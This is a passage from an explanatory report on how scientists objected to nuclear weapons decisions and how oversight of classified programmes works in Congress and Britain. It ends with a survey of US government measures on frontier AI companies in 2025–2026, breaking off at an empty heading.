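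Truman announced the same day that work would continue on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. In his letter to Lilienthal, described in *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (2023), he ordered a study of whether the weapon was feasible and restricted further official statements about it. In March he secretly ordered an all-out effort, according to The New York Review of Books. The advisers had wanted the government to release enough information for the public to understand the choice, but most of their report stayed secret until 1974.

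Their advice therefore failed, although they had official standing and the support of most of the commission. Whether it should have succeeded is still disputed. Coffey thinks it would have made no real difference if Truman had accepted it, because the Soviet Union would have built a hydrogen bomb and the United States would then have rushed to build its own. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, defended the advisers in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*. He argued that waiting would have done the United States little harm, since it had a large lead in ordinary atomic bombs and could have caught up quickly. The two men largely agree on what would have happened, but York also valued the chance, however small, that neither country would go ahead.

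That chance was probably very small in 1950. Andrei Sakharov, who was then working on the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness.

### The hearing that ended Oppenheimer's influence

Oppenheimer left the advisory committee in 1952 but remained a consultant with access to secrets. He had made powerful enemies. According to The New York Review of Books, Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence blamed him for delaying a second weapons laboratory. In November 1953 William Borden, a former congressional aide, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. The letter contained nothing new, but the government had recently tightened its standards for security clearance. President Eisenhower suspended Oppenheimer's access in December.

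Kenneth Nichols, who had forwarded Szilard's petition to Groves in 1945, was now the commission's general manager and signed the charges. Most concerned Oppenheimer's communist friends and relatives before and during the war. One accused him of opposing the hydrogen bomb even after Truman had approved it, and of discouraging other scientists from working on it.

A three-man board heard the case in April and May 1954. Its lawyer, Roger Robb, could use secret files that Oppenheimer's lawyers could not see. Robb used confidential advice that Oppenheimer had given in 1949, at the government's request, as evidence against him. When Oppenheimer tried to describe his opposition as limited, Robb reminded him that he had signed a statement that the bomb "should never be produced". An extract in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* shows that Oppenheimer had to admit this meant opposing the whole programme.

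Fermi, Conant and Lilienthal were among those who testified for Oppenheimer. Rabi told the board that "if you don't want to consult the guy, you don't consult him" (quoted in Polenberg 2002, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*). The government could have let his contract run out.

The board found Oppenheimer loyal but recommended by two votes to one against restoring his clearance. The commission agreed by four votes to one on 29 June, a day before his contract expired. Smyth cast the dissenting vote.

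Oppenheimer's opposition to the Super seems to have been only one of the reasons he lost his clearance in 1954. He admitted having lied to security officers in 1943 about an approach on behalf of the Soviet Union, and the commission's majority said it was judging his character and associations, not his advice. Fermi and Rabi had condemned the Super more harshly and kept their clearances. But the commission had known most of the damaging facts when it cleared him in 1947. The differences by 1954 were his record of unwelcome advice, stricter rules and the political climate. Oppenheimer died in 1967. In December 2022 the US energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, cancelled the 1954 decision on the grounds that the commission had used an unfair process and broken its own rules.

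### Andrei Sakharov and Soviet nuclear tests

As a leading designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, Sakharov could reach the men in charge, though he could not campaign in public or lobby an independent parliament. In 1958 he published an estimate that each megaton exploded in the atmosphere would eventually claim about 10,000 victims, mostly through small doses of radiation spread over many generations. The article suited the Soviet government, which was then urging Britain and the United States to stop testing.

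When the government prepared to resume its own tests that autumn, Sakharov persuaded Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet bomb project, to fly to the Crimea and ask Khrushchev to wait. Khrushchev refused. In July 1961, Khrushchev told a meeting of scientists that the country would end a later pause in testing, and Sakharov passed him a note of protest. According to Sakharov's memoirs, Khrushchev said over lunch that he would be a jellyfish, and no head of government, if he listened to people like Sakharov. Sakharov then helped design the largest bomb ever exploded, which the Soviet Union tested that October.

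In September 1962 Sakharov tried to stop a test that he considered a needless duplicate of another. He telephoned Khrushchev the day before, but the test went ahead.

Sakharov may have had more success with a treaty. That summer he had suggested to the minister responsible for nuclear weapons that the Soviet Union accept a ban on all tests except underground ones, which were the hardest to detect. The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain signed such a treaty in August 1963. But Eisenhower had proposed a ban on atmospheric tests in 1959, and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had given both sides a strong reason to negotiate. Sakharov perhaps helped Soviet officials to take up an existing idea.

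He suffered surprisingly little for these private appeals, and in 1962 he received another of the country's highest honours. The authorities punished him after he went public. In 1968 his essay on peace and intellectual freedom reached the West, and they removed him from secret work. In January 1980, after he criticised the invasion of Afghanistan, they banished him to the closed city of Gorky, where he stayed for almost seven years.

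### Refusing to do the work

On 12 April 1957 eighteen leading West German physicists and chemists announced in the Göttingen declaration that they would take no part in making, testing or using nuclear weapons. The signers included Otto Hahn, Werner Heisenberg and Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, who had all worked on uranium research for Germany during the war. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer had recently described tactical nuclear weapons as little more than a development of artillery, and his government wanted them for the West German army. The signers advised the country to do without nuclear weapons.

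Adenauer complained that the scientists lacked the knowledge to judge the matter and had not come to him first. He then met several of them and assured them that West Germany would not make its own nuclear weapons, so it did not need their help. The country had already promised its allies in 1954 not to make them on its territory. He won an absolute majority in that September's election, and in March 1958 parliament approved equipping the army to use American warheads.

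The eighteen had thus refused work that nobody was publicly offering them, and they kept their careers. Their refusal might still have mattered, because Adenauer's defence minister was soon negotiating in private with France and Italy to build nuclear weapons together. Charles de Gaulle ended those talks after taking power in France in 1958. West Germany never acquired its own bomb, but pressure from its allies explains this better than the declaration does.

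American scientists organised a much larger refusal in the 1980s. In 1983 President Reagan announced a programme, later named the Strategic Defense Initiative, to develop defences against nuclear missiles. In 1985 physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois began circulating pledges not to seek or accept money from it. By May 1986 about 6,500 people had signed, roughly 3,700 of them professors and senior researchers and 2,800 graduate students and junior researchers. The organisers said the signers included more than half of the professors in the country's twenty leading physics departments.

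Pentagon officials answered that they were still receiving far more research proposals than they could pay for. Most of the programme's money went to companies and government laboratories, so a boycott by universities could not shut it down. The pledge may have worked better as a public protest, because it showed Congress that many of the country's physicists considered the plan unworkable or dangerous. Congress repeatedly gave Reagan less money than he asked for, but members were also worried about the budget, arms control and disappointing technical results. The Clinton administration scaled the programme back in 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Signers gave up possible grants, a much smaller loss for a senior professor with other funding than for a student looking for a first job.

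### Mordechai Vanunu's disclosure

Vanunu worked as a technician at Israel's nuclear centre near Dimona for about nine years, until 1985. Israel neither confirmed nor denied having nuclear weapons, and he had agreed in writing to keep his work secret. He secretly took about sixty photographs inside the plant and in 1986 gave them to *The Sunday Times* in London, which had nuclear scientists question him and check the material. On 5 October the paper reported that Israel might have 100 to 200 nuclear weapons, many more than most outside experts had thought.

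By then Vanunu had disappeared. A woman working for Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, had persuaded him to fly with her to Rome, where agents drugged him and took him to Israel by sea. A court tried him in secret and in 1988 sentenced him to eighteen years for treason and espionage. He served all eighteen, more than eleven of them in solitary confinement. After his release in 2004 the government barred him from leaving the country or speaking to foreigners without permission.

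Vanunu said he wanted Israelis to know what their government was doing in their name. He greatly improved public knowledge of the arsenal, and in this case the result can be credited to him with some confidence, because nobody else had published comparable evidence. But Israel continued the weapons programme and its policy of not acknowledging it. Its parliament held its first open debate on nuclear weapons only in February 2000, and the debate was brief.

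His critics argue that he endangered a small country by exposing the weapons it relied on to deter its neighbours. His supporters reply that he gave the evidence to a newspaper, not an enemy. This is a better defence against the charge of treason than against the charge of recklessness, because foreign intelligence services also read newspapers.

### The cases compared

| Case | Access | Timing | Demand | Outcome | Personal cost |
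|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotblat, 1944 | Head of the British mission | Before the first test | Permission to leave | He left, and work continued | Surveillance, lost papers, barred from the US until 1964 |
| May-Johnson campaign, 1945–46 | Congress and the press | While the bill was pending | Civilian control and freer research | Civilian control, but strict secrecy | Little at first, later suspicion for some |
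| General Advisory Committee, 1949 | The commission and, through it, Truman | Before the decision | No all-out effort on the hydrogen bomb | Truman went ahead | Helped cost Oppenheimer his clearance |
| Sakharov, 1958–62 | Ministers and Khrushchev | Mostly after the leadership had decided | Fewer or no tests | Tests continued, with a partial ban in 1963 | Little until he went public |
| Göttingen declaration, 1957 | Press, then Adenauer | Before parliament's vote | No German nuclear weapons | Army trained with American warheads, but no German bomb | Little |
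| Missile-defence pledges, 1985–86 | Press and Congress | During early research | An end to the programme | Research continued on reduced budgets | Lost grants |
| Vanunu, 1986 | A foreign newspaper | Long after Israel had the bomb | Public knowledge | Disclosure, but no change of policy | Eighteen years in prison |

Access to the leader did not guarantee influence. Sakharov could telephone Khrushchev, and the advisory committee's report reached Truman, but Khrushchev and Truman could each reject the advice without persuading anyone else, and both did. The campaigners against the May-Johnson bill had less direct access to the president, but they could appeal to several hundred legislators and needed to persuade only enough of them to slow the bill down.

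### The reply that leaders should decide

In October 1945 Oppenheimer visited Byrnes, by then secretary of state, and urged him to begin talks with Stalin about atomic energy. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Secretaries of State, War, and Navy* (1945) record Byrnes's account of his answer, which was that he admired Oppenheimer's scientific work but did not think Oppenheimer knew the facts of international affairs or had responsibility for them. Byrnes said the American people had elected Truman, so the responsibility belonged to Truman and himself. *H-Bomb, Decision to Build* reports a similar complaint from the Joint Chiefs in the hydrogen bomb debate, that scientists had no business recommending strategy. In his announcement, quoted by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Truman justified the decision by citing his duty as commander in chief.

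Many of the objectors accepted that elected officials should decide. The atomic energy commissioners wrote to Truman that the decision was his, and Smyth admitted that he had no special competence in military and diplomatic questions. Scientists, unlike a president, cannot be voted out of office. They also disagreed with one another. Teller and Lawrence wanted the hydrogen bomb as strongly as Oppenheimer opposed it, so a president who deferred to scientists would still have had to choose which ones to follow.

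But the principle is only about who should decide, and most of these objectors were asking for the decision-maker to listen or for the public to be told. Truman had been elected only as vice president, in 1944, by voters who knew nothing about the bomb. His 1950 decision on the Super was lawful, but he made it after hearing little discussion of his advisers' reasons. Khrushchev, who had not come to office through a competitive election, gave Sakharov much the same answer as Byrnes gave Oppenheimer.

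The reply is strongest against an official who keeps obstructing a decision after elected leaders have lawfully made it, which was one of the charges against Oppenheimer. It is a much weaker reason to hide an objection from Congress. When legislators heard the scientists' objections to the May-Johnson bill, they changed the legislation themselves. Vanunu's case is harder to judge. He broke a secrecy policy that successive elected governments had maintained, but Israeli voters had never been able to approve or reject an arsenal their leaders would not admit existed.

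## How does oversight of classified programmes work, and how well?

In 1944 the War Department chose which members of Congress to tell about the atomic bomb, but since 1946 Congress has had legal rights to information about secret programmes. Those rights have worked best when a committee had expert staff and enough informed members to argue among themselves. They are weakest for the most sensitive programmes, because officials may brief only a few senior members, who often cannot ask anyone for advice.

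### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

In 1946, Congress put the bomb programme under the Atomic Energy Commission and created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, made up of nine senators and nine representatives, to oversee the commission. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, a 2004 study of whether to create a similar committee for intelligence, cites scholars who considered the Joint Committee probably the most powerful committee in the history of Congress.

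The Atomic Energy Commission had to keep Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy "fully and currently informed". Every atomic energy bill went to the committee, the only permanent joint committee in modern times that could write legislation. It had about 20 staff, when most committees were limited to ten. From 1951 the commission also had to put certain decisions before the committee for 30 days, beginning with exchanges of atomic secrets with other countries, so that Congress had time to block them. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that vetoes of this kind were unconstitutional.

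The committee therefore heard about plans before officials had settled them, and it used this position mainly to push for larger programmes. From late 1949 it pressed a cautious commission to expand them. Some observers credit it with the decision to build the hydrogen bomb, though Truman seems to have needed little persuading. It disregarded budget ceilings that ruled out projects it wanted, and it defended the commission against critics elsewhere in Congress. Craig Hosmer, a committee member, complained in 1960 that it was often unclear which decisions belonged to the committee and which to the commission.

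The committee also kept what it knew from the rest of Congress. Senator Stuart Symington served on the Armed Services Committee for eighteen years without learning how many atomic weapons the military had or where they were. He found out only after he joined the Joint Committee in 1971. He was shocked by how much influence Admiral Hyman Rickover, the champion of the Navy's nuclear submarines, had over the committee. In July 1974 Symington introduced a bill to give the Senate the nuclear information it needed for its decisions. According to a document at the Ford Library, the committee voted unanimously to propose its own bill instead.

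By then many people were worried about reactor safety, and critics objected that the commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and divided its work between a regulator and a research agency. In 1976 Common Cause, a campaigning group, called the Joint Committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry". Congress abolished the committee in an act approved in September 1977 (U.S. Congress, 1977).

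The charge of advocacy was largely fair. The committee had the information and power that oversight requires, but its members shared the commission's goals and seldom asked whether the programme should be smaller. Other legislators could not easily correct the committee, because they lacked its information and usually had only its bill to vote on.

### The Church Committee

Congress had no comparable committee for the intelligence agencies. A few senior members of the armed services and appropriations committees supervised them informally until December 1974, when Seymour Hersh reported in the *New York Times* that the CIA had been spying on antiwar activists. A month later the Senate voted 82 to 4 to investigate, and Frank Church of Idaho chaired the inquiry.

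The U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Senate Select Committee to Study Governmental Operations with Respect to Intelligence Activities* reports that the Church Committee had 150 staff at its peak, and that in sixteen months it interviewed about 800 witnesses and went through 110,000 documents. Church and his Republican vice-chairman, John Tower, had obtained a promise of cooperation from President Gerald Ford. Investigators learned where to look from agencies' internal reports, such as a CIA collection known as the "Family Jewels".

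The committee revealed that the National Security Agency had monitored messages to and from the United States, and that the FBI had tried to disrupt political groups and discredit people such as Martin Luther King Jr. It found abuses under presidents of both parties since Franklin Roosevelt and blamed them mainly on the failure to apply constitutional checks. Tower agreed there had been excesses but warned Congress not to restrict the president unnecessarily.

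The Senate set up a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House followed in 1977. In 1978 Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which created a special court to approve wiretaps. These reforms began with a newspaper story about abuses that the informal supervisors had either missed or left alone for decades.

### The Gang of Eight

A covert action is an operation to influence events abroad in which the United States hides its role. The president must normally report one to both congressional intelligence committees before it starts. In April 1980 President Jimmy Carter told neither committee in advance about his failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran. Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, suggested that future presidents who feared leaks could tell fewer members. Congress adopted a version of this the same year.

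The smaller group, known as the Gang of Eight, consists of the majority and minority leaders of both chambers and the senior member from each party on each intelligence committee. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* (2013), the president may tell only these eight about a covert action when "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests" make it essential, and he must give written reasons. Within 180 days he must either inform all the committees' members or explain to them why he still cannot, so the others at least learn that he is withholding something.

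The eight cannot veto an operation. They can raise objections with the president, or persuade their committees not to refill the CIA reserve fund that usually pays for new operations, but persuading the committees means telling their colleagues about the operation. The senators who sponsored the 1980 rule expected the eight to decide when to tell them. The committees' published rules do not seem to include a procedure for this. In 2009 the House committee tried to take the decision to limit briefings away from the president. President Barack Obama's advisers threatened a veto, and Congress settled for the written reasons and the 180-day rule.

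### Special access and waived programmes

Military technology comes under a different law, 10 USC 119, which Congress passed in 1987. Besides the annual report due on 1 March, the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* requires a report by 1 February on each new special access programme, giving its estimated cost and listing similar existing programmes. The Pentagon may not start a programme until it has notified the defence committees and 30 days have passed. According to the Federation of American Scientists, members of these committees can see all the programmes except waived ones, while other members of Congress need the Pentagon's agreement.

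The secretary of defense can waive parts of the reports, case by case, if he decides that including them would harm national security. He must then give the omitted information, and his reasons, to the chair and senior minority member of each defence committee. This group is usually counted as eight people, but the statute also names the two appropriations subcommittees on defence, which could make it twelve. It is separate from the Gang of Eight, although the same person can belong to both.

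The waiver clause covers the reports but not the 30-day notice. Read literally, the statute therefore requires the Pentagon to tell the full committees that a waived programme is about to start, even if it tells them little else. It is not publicly known whether the Pentagon reads it this way. The Department of Defense's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024) says only that waived programmes "remain subject to congressional oversight". Under an older directive, *DoDD 5205.07*, committee staff directors could also see waived programmes, but the Pentagon kept custody of all the papers.

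The duty to send the two annual reports ended on 31 December 2021, according to an editorial note in the statute. Under the Pentagon's 2024 rules, officials must still help prepare reports to Congress, so the practice has probably continued in some form. Congress has also barred the secretary of defense from cutting off access that the defence committees already had when the defence act for 2022 became law, as PolicyRisk summarises it.

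The U.S. Code has another rule that could apply to secret programmes in agencies that do not already report under a similar law. Officials in those agencies must notify congressional leaders 30 days before starting a programme and brief them before spending money on it.

### A waived programme through one budget year

Suppose the Pentagon wants to build a secret undersea drone and the secretary has waived the normal reports. The table follows the money for the programme's first fiscal year, which starts on 1 October. The internal steps are based on the Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024) and the instruction issued with it.

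| Time | Who learns something | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| Previous autumn | Deputy secretary of defense, and a few Pentagon lawyers, budget officials and cost analysts | The drone's purpose, legal basis and estimated cost |
| February | The public and most of Congress | A defence budget that includes the money under a vague heading or in a classified total |
| February and March | Eight to twelve committee leaders, and perhaps their staff directors | Purpose, milestones, cost and the reason for the waiver |
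| Before work starts | Other members of the defence committees | At most, that a new programme exists |
| Spring and summer | The same committee leaders | Answers to their questions in closed briefings |
| Summer and autumn | All 535 members, who vote on the defence bills | The overall sums, but nothing about the drone |
| From 1 October | Contractors' cleared employees | What they need for their own tasks |

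The committee leaders know much more than the seven legislators who heard about the atomic bomb in 1944, and they are entitled to the information every year. They can cut the drone's budget. But if they doubt the cost estimate, they probably cannot show it to an outside engineer, and the analysts who are supposed to provide an independent check work for the secretary of defense. A leader who wanted to cancel the drone would also struggle to explain why to the colleagues whose votes might be needed.

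### How cleared employees can complain

Intelligence staff can report an "urgent concern", such as a serious violation of law or a false statement to Congress, to their agency's inspector general under a procedure that Congress created in 1998. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the concern seems credible. If it does, the head of the agency has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. If the inspector general rejects it, the employee may approach the committees directly, but must first tell the head of the agency and follow directions on how to do so securely. An employee who believes that a secret programme is breaking the law has no legal right to give classified evidence to a newspaper.

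The procedure excludes differences of opinion about public policy. Szilard's petition and the advice against the hydrogen bomb would not have qualified, because neither accused anyone of breaking the law.

A 2012 presidential directive and a 2014 law forbid agencies to punish people for using these channels, including by revoking their security clearances. Congress extended similar protection to contractors' employees in 2018. A person who suffers retaliation can ask a panel of three inspectors general to review the case, but the panel can only recommend a remedy. Courts seldom help, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that they should generally not second-guess clearance decisions.

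The U.S. Code requires secrecy agreements for outsiders who do intelligence work to allow disclosures to Congress, and to authorised officials when needed to report a crime. But almost no member of Congress is cleared to hear the details of a waived programme. In September, Wagner (2026) reported in *Bill would let federal whistleblowers sue if disciplined over violating NDAs* that the Trump administration was considering drastically expanding secrecy agreements for federal employees. Democrats from Virginia responded with a bill that would let whistleblowers sue.

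### Inspectors general and the privacy board since 2025

These channels depend heavily on inspectors general, who audit and investigate their own agencies and report to Congress. Their independence is limited even in normal times. The secretary of defense can stop the Pentagon's inspector general from examining certain sensitive matters, but must then tell Congress.

On 24 January 2025 President Trump dismissed about seventeen inspectors general, including the Pentagon's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law required. A federal judge ruled in September 2025 that the dismissals were unlawful but declined to reinstate the officials, reasoning that Trump could give the notice and dismiss them again. Under this ruling, a president risks little by ignoring the notice rule.

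A complaint can take months to reach Congress. In May 2025 an intelligence employee made a complaint about Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence. It had still not reached Congress when the case became public in February 2026. Gabbard's office said that the complaint was baseless and that the inspector general's office had not found it credible. After press reports, and about nine months after the complaint was made, the inspector general showed a redacted version to members of the Gang of Eight. Outsiders cannot tell whether the complaint had merit.

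The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a five-member body that reviews counterterrorism programmes, lost its quorum in January 2025, when Trump removed its three Democrats and left one member. Two of the three sued and won in May, but an appeals court suspended the ruling that summer while it considered the case. Even with a quorum, the board could not have examined the imagined drone, because its remit is limited to counterterrorism.

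### Senator Rockefeller's letter

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the National Security Agency to intercept some Americans' international communications without warrants from the court created in 1978. Officials briefed only a few congressional leaders. John Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, attended a briefing in July 2003 and wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney the same day (UPI, 2005).

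Jay Rockefeller wrote his letter to Cheney by hand. Emptywheel's *Jay Rockefeller's Surveillance Machines* (2010) quotes him as saying he was "neither a technician nor an attorney". Because he could not consult staff or counsel on his own, he felt unable to fully evaluate the surveillance, "much less endorse" it. He also thought it sounded like a data-mining project that the Senate was defunding. There is no evidence that Cheney replied, according to a passage from James Risen's *State of War* reproduced by the EFF.

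Rockefeller released his copy in December 2005, after the *New York Times* had revealed the surveillance. Pat Roberts, the committee's Republican chairman, said he had never heard Rockefeller object. The Washington Times (2005) quotes him as saying that a senator has "significant tools" to influence the executive and that "feigning helplessness is not one of those tools". Rockefeller answered that he had raised his concerns from the first day. *Cheney Defends Domestic Spying* (Los Angeles Times) reports that when reporters asked the White House how briefed members could have acted on their concerns, its spokesman told them to ask Congress.

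Roberts had a point, since Rockefeller could have demanded a lawyer or tried to hold up the agency's funding. But a senator would need to be fairly sure that the surveillance was illegal before starting such a fight, and Rockefeller had no one to help him find out. Lawyers at the Justice Department had access to the legal opinions, and in March 2004 several threatened to resign over part of the programme, and Bush changed it.

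The narrow briefings may well have been improper, too. Dennis Blair, Obama's first director of national intelligence, told the Senate that neither this surveillance nor the CIA's detention programme had been a covert action, so the Gang of Eight procedure should not have applied to either, as the Federation of American Scientists noted. In 2008, once all of Congress could debate the issue, it authorised much of this kind of surveillance, with some supervision by the court.

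### The Navy's A-12

The A-12, a stealth attack aircraft for the Navy's carriers, was a special access programme. In January 1988 McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics won a contract to develop it for no more than about $4.8 billion. In April 1990 Cheney, then secretary of defense, told Congress that the programme was in good shape. Five weeks later the companies told the Navy that the first flight would be more than a year late and that they could not absorb the extra cost.

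A Navy inquiry found that a cost analyst had predicted a large overrun, but that managers had preferred more optimistic figures. The Navy disciplined three officers. Cheney cancelled the aircraft in January 1991, saying that nobody could tell him how much more it would cost. The government had spent about $2.7 billion and never received an aircraft.

Congress had legal access to the programme but failed to catch the problem because the secretary who testified did not know about it. Secrecy was only one cause, since managers of unclassified weapons programmes also hide bad news, but it meant that fewer people could question the schedule. The companies later claimed that the government had made things worse by withholding what it had learned from earlier stealth aircraft. The courts never decided whether this was true, because the Supreme Court held in 2011 that they could not examine the claim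 without exposing military secrets. The dispute ended in 2014, when the companies agreed to provide about $400 million in goods and services.

### The Senate study of CIA detention

From 2002 the CIA held suspected terrorists in secret prisons and subjected some to waterboarding and other brutal treatment. For four years it briefed mainly the leaders of the intelligence committees. The full Senate committee learned about the programme in September 2006, a few hours before Bush announced it.

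In March 2009, after reports that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of interrogations, the Senate committee voted 14 to 1 to investigate. Its staff reviewed more than six million pages of CIA records and wrote a study of about 6,700 pages. They concluded that the harsh methods had not been an effective way to obtain intelligence, and that the CIA had repeatedly given inaccurate information to Congress, the White House and the Justice Department. The CIA accepted some criticisms but disputed the conclusion about the methods' effectiveness, as did most of the committee's Republicans. They also objected that the staff had not interviewed the CIA officers involved. The staff had avoided interviews because of an ongoing criminal investigation.

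While the two sides argued over the findings, CIA employees searched computer files that the committee's staff were using. John Brennan, the CIA's director, at first denied this, but apologised in July 2014 after the agency's inspector general confirmed it. The committee published a summary of about 500 pages that December, but the full study remains classified.

The study shows how much a committee can find out when it has several years, a dedicated staff and the agency's own documents. But Obama had ended the programme by executive order before the investigation began. The main practical result came in 2015, when Congress limited all government interrogators to the methods in an Army manual.

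### Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee

Britain's Parliament has had an intelligence committee since 1994, with stronger powers since 2013. The prime minister nominates its nine members, who come from both houses, and can remove passages from its reports before publication. Ministers can refuse to give the committee some kinds of sensitive information.

The committee ran into these limits in its inquiry into detainees. It documented hundreds of cases in which British officers knew of or suspected mistreatment by other countries, but cut the inquiry short in 2018 because the government would not let it question the officers it needed. In October 2019 it sent the prime minister a report on Russian interference, which the government did not clear for publication until after that December's election.

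The committee also has no general authority over secret weapons. In the 1970s successive British governments spent about £1 billion on Chevaline, an upgrade to the country's nuclear missiles, before telling Parliament about it in January 1980. The committee's present powers might not prevent another such case.

### The case for telling only a few

The executive's main argument for briefing only a few members of Congress is that each additional person makes a leak more likely, and a leak can get people killed or warn an adversary. In November 1949, for example, Senator Edwin Johnson, a member of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, revealed on television that the United States was working on a far more powerful bomb, during the secret debate about whether to build it. Supporters of limited briefings also argue that a president who cannot limit his audience may tell nobody, as Carter did in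 1980. They add, according to the Congressional Research Service, that briefed members can still complain to the president and use the budget to stop a programme.

Critics reply that these members cannot take notes, consult a lawyer or discuss the matter with colleagues on their own committee. They also say that presidents have used the procedure too often and provided too little information.

The executive's argument is persuasive for a rescue mission that will be over in a week, and Congress seems to have had such short operations in mind in 1980. The argument is much weaker for a programme that lasts for years and employs thousands of people. So many people outside Congress already know the secret that telling a few more cleared lawyers and engineers on the committees' staffs would add little risk. Rockefeller could also have consulted them.

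## How much control do governments have over advanced AI programmes now?

In late 2026, private companies build the most capable American AI systems, and no federal law requires them to seek approval before training or releasing one. The government is a large customer, and since June it has been asking for early access to new models. It has barred one leading developer, Anthropic, from Pentagon work after a dispute over how the military could use the company's models. But no official controls research, staff and spending at these companies the way Groves did in the Manhattan Project.

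### The Genesis Mission

In *Launching the Genesis Mission*, an executive order of 24 November 2025 printed in the Federal Register, President Trump called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", but he ordered something more modest. The Energy Department, which inherited the Manhattan Project's laboratories, is to build a computing platform that combines its supercomputers with the government's scientific data. Researchers will use it to train models for particular sciences and to develop AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research.

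The department had 60 days to list at least 20 problems in fields such as biotechnology, nuclear energy and semiconductors, and 270 days, until 21 August 2026, to try to demonstrate the platform on one of them. Companies can join through research agreements, but the order gives the department no authority over the models they build for themselves.

The order also provides no money, so Congress can limit the mission through the normal budget. The energy secretary must report on it every year to the president, but not to Congress. The mission is public, though some of its work may be classified. It applies AI to science rather than taking over frontier AI for the government.

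### Early access to new models

The executive order of 2 June 2026 deals more directly with frontier models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as treating AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains that the order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, 60 days to develop classified tests of how well models can hack. These agencies also decide what score makes a system a "covered frontier model". Its developer can then choose whether to offer the government up to 30 days of early access. Because the tests are classified, outsiders will have trouble checking whether the threshold is sensible or finding out which companies cooperated.

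Trump had planned to sign a broader order on 21 May but postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects". He reportedly changed his mind after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggests that the voluntary scheme could still become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight.

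On 5 June Trump told reporters that the government might take shares in AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, notes that the socialist senator Bernie Sanders had made a similar argument days earlier. Trump's remark was not an order, and owning shares would not necessarily give the government control. When it took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, it agreed not to take a board seat.

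### The accord of 29 September

Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) names the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The accord is formally titled the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Its four steps centre on internal controls and independent audits.

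Officials and the companies set dates for some of these steps on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company has until 31 December 2026 to set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor to check the safety of its models. The companies also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date.

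These promises are more specific than those AI companies usually make to a government. But the companies choose and pay their own auditors, and no official can fine a company or stop a model if the audit goes badly. The accord therefore provides only part of what oversight requires, because the auditors can obtain information but cannot impose consequences.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a task force on AI, which he has begun calling "super intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Its vice-chairs are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*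 (Carter, 2026). Hindustan Times also names Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as a member, and lists Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice as outside participants.

The White House has released little detail, so the group's charter is known mainly from press reports. According to these, the group will review AI risks to banking, energy, transport, farming, water and emergency services. It will also consider standards for advanced models, civil liberties and the possible harm from too much regulation. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

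By 16 October the group had started work and told AI companies to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The instruction came with a warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Yet the reported charter includes the question of whether companies should be legally required to report security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards, which suggests that the group has no general power to make them do so now. Its report to Trump is due around mid-February 2027.

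Clayton, who used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), has said he expects rules for AI to develop through dialogue. He has pointed to how the SEC and the Federal Reserve manage risk. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the task force had no lasting strategy approved by Congress. Her objection has some merit, because Trump could dissolve the task force or ignore its report without anyone's approval.

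The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. It includes FBI representatives and will coordinate investigations and lawsuits involving AI (Bracewell, *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*, 2026). Its stated targets are foreign governments, criminal organisations, and people or companies that use AI unlawfully. It can therefore help prosecutors use existing law against an AI company, but it gives them no new laws to use.

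### AI on classified networks

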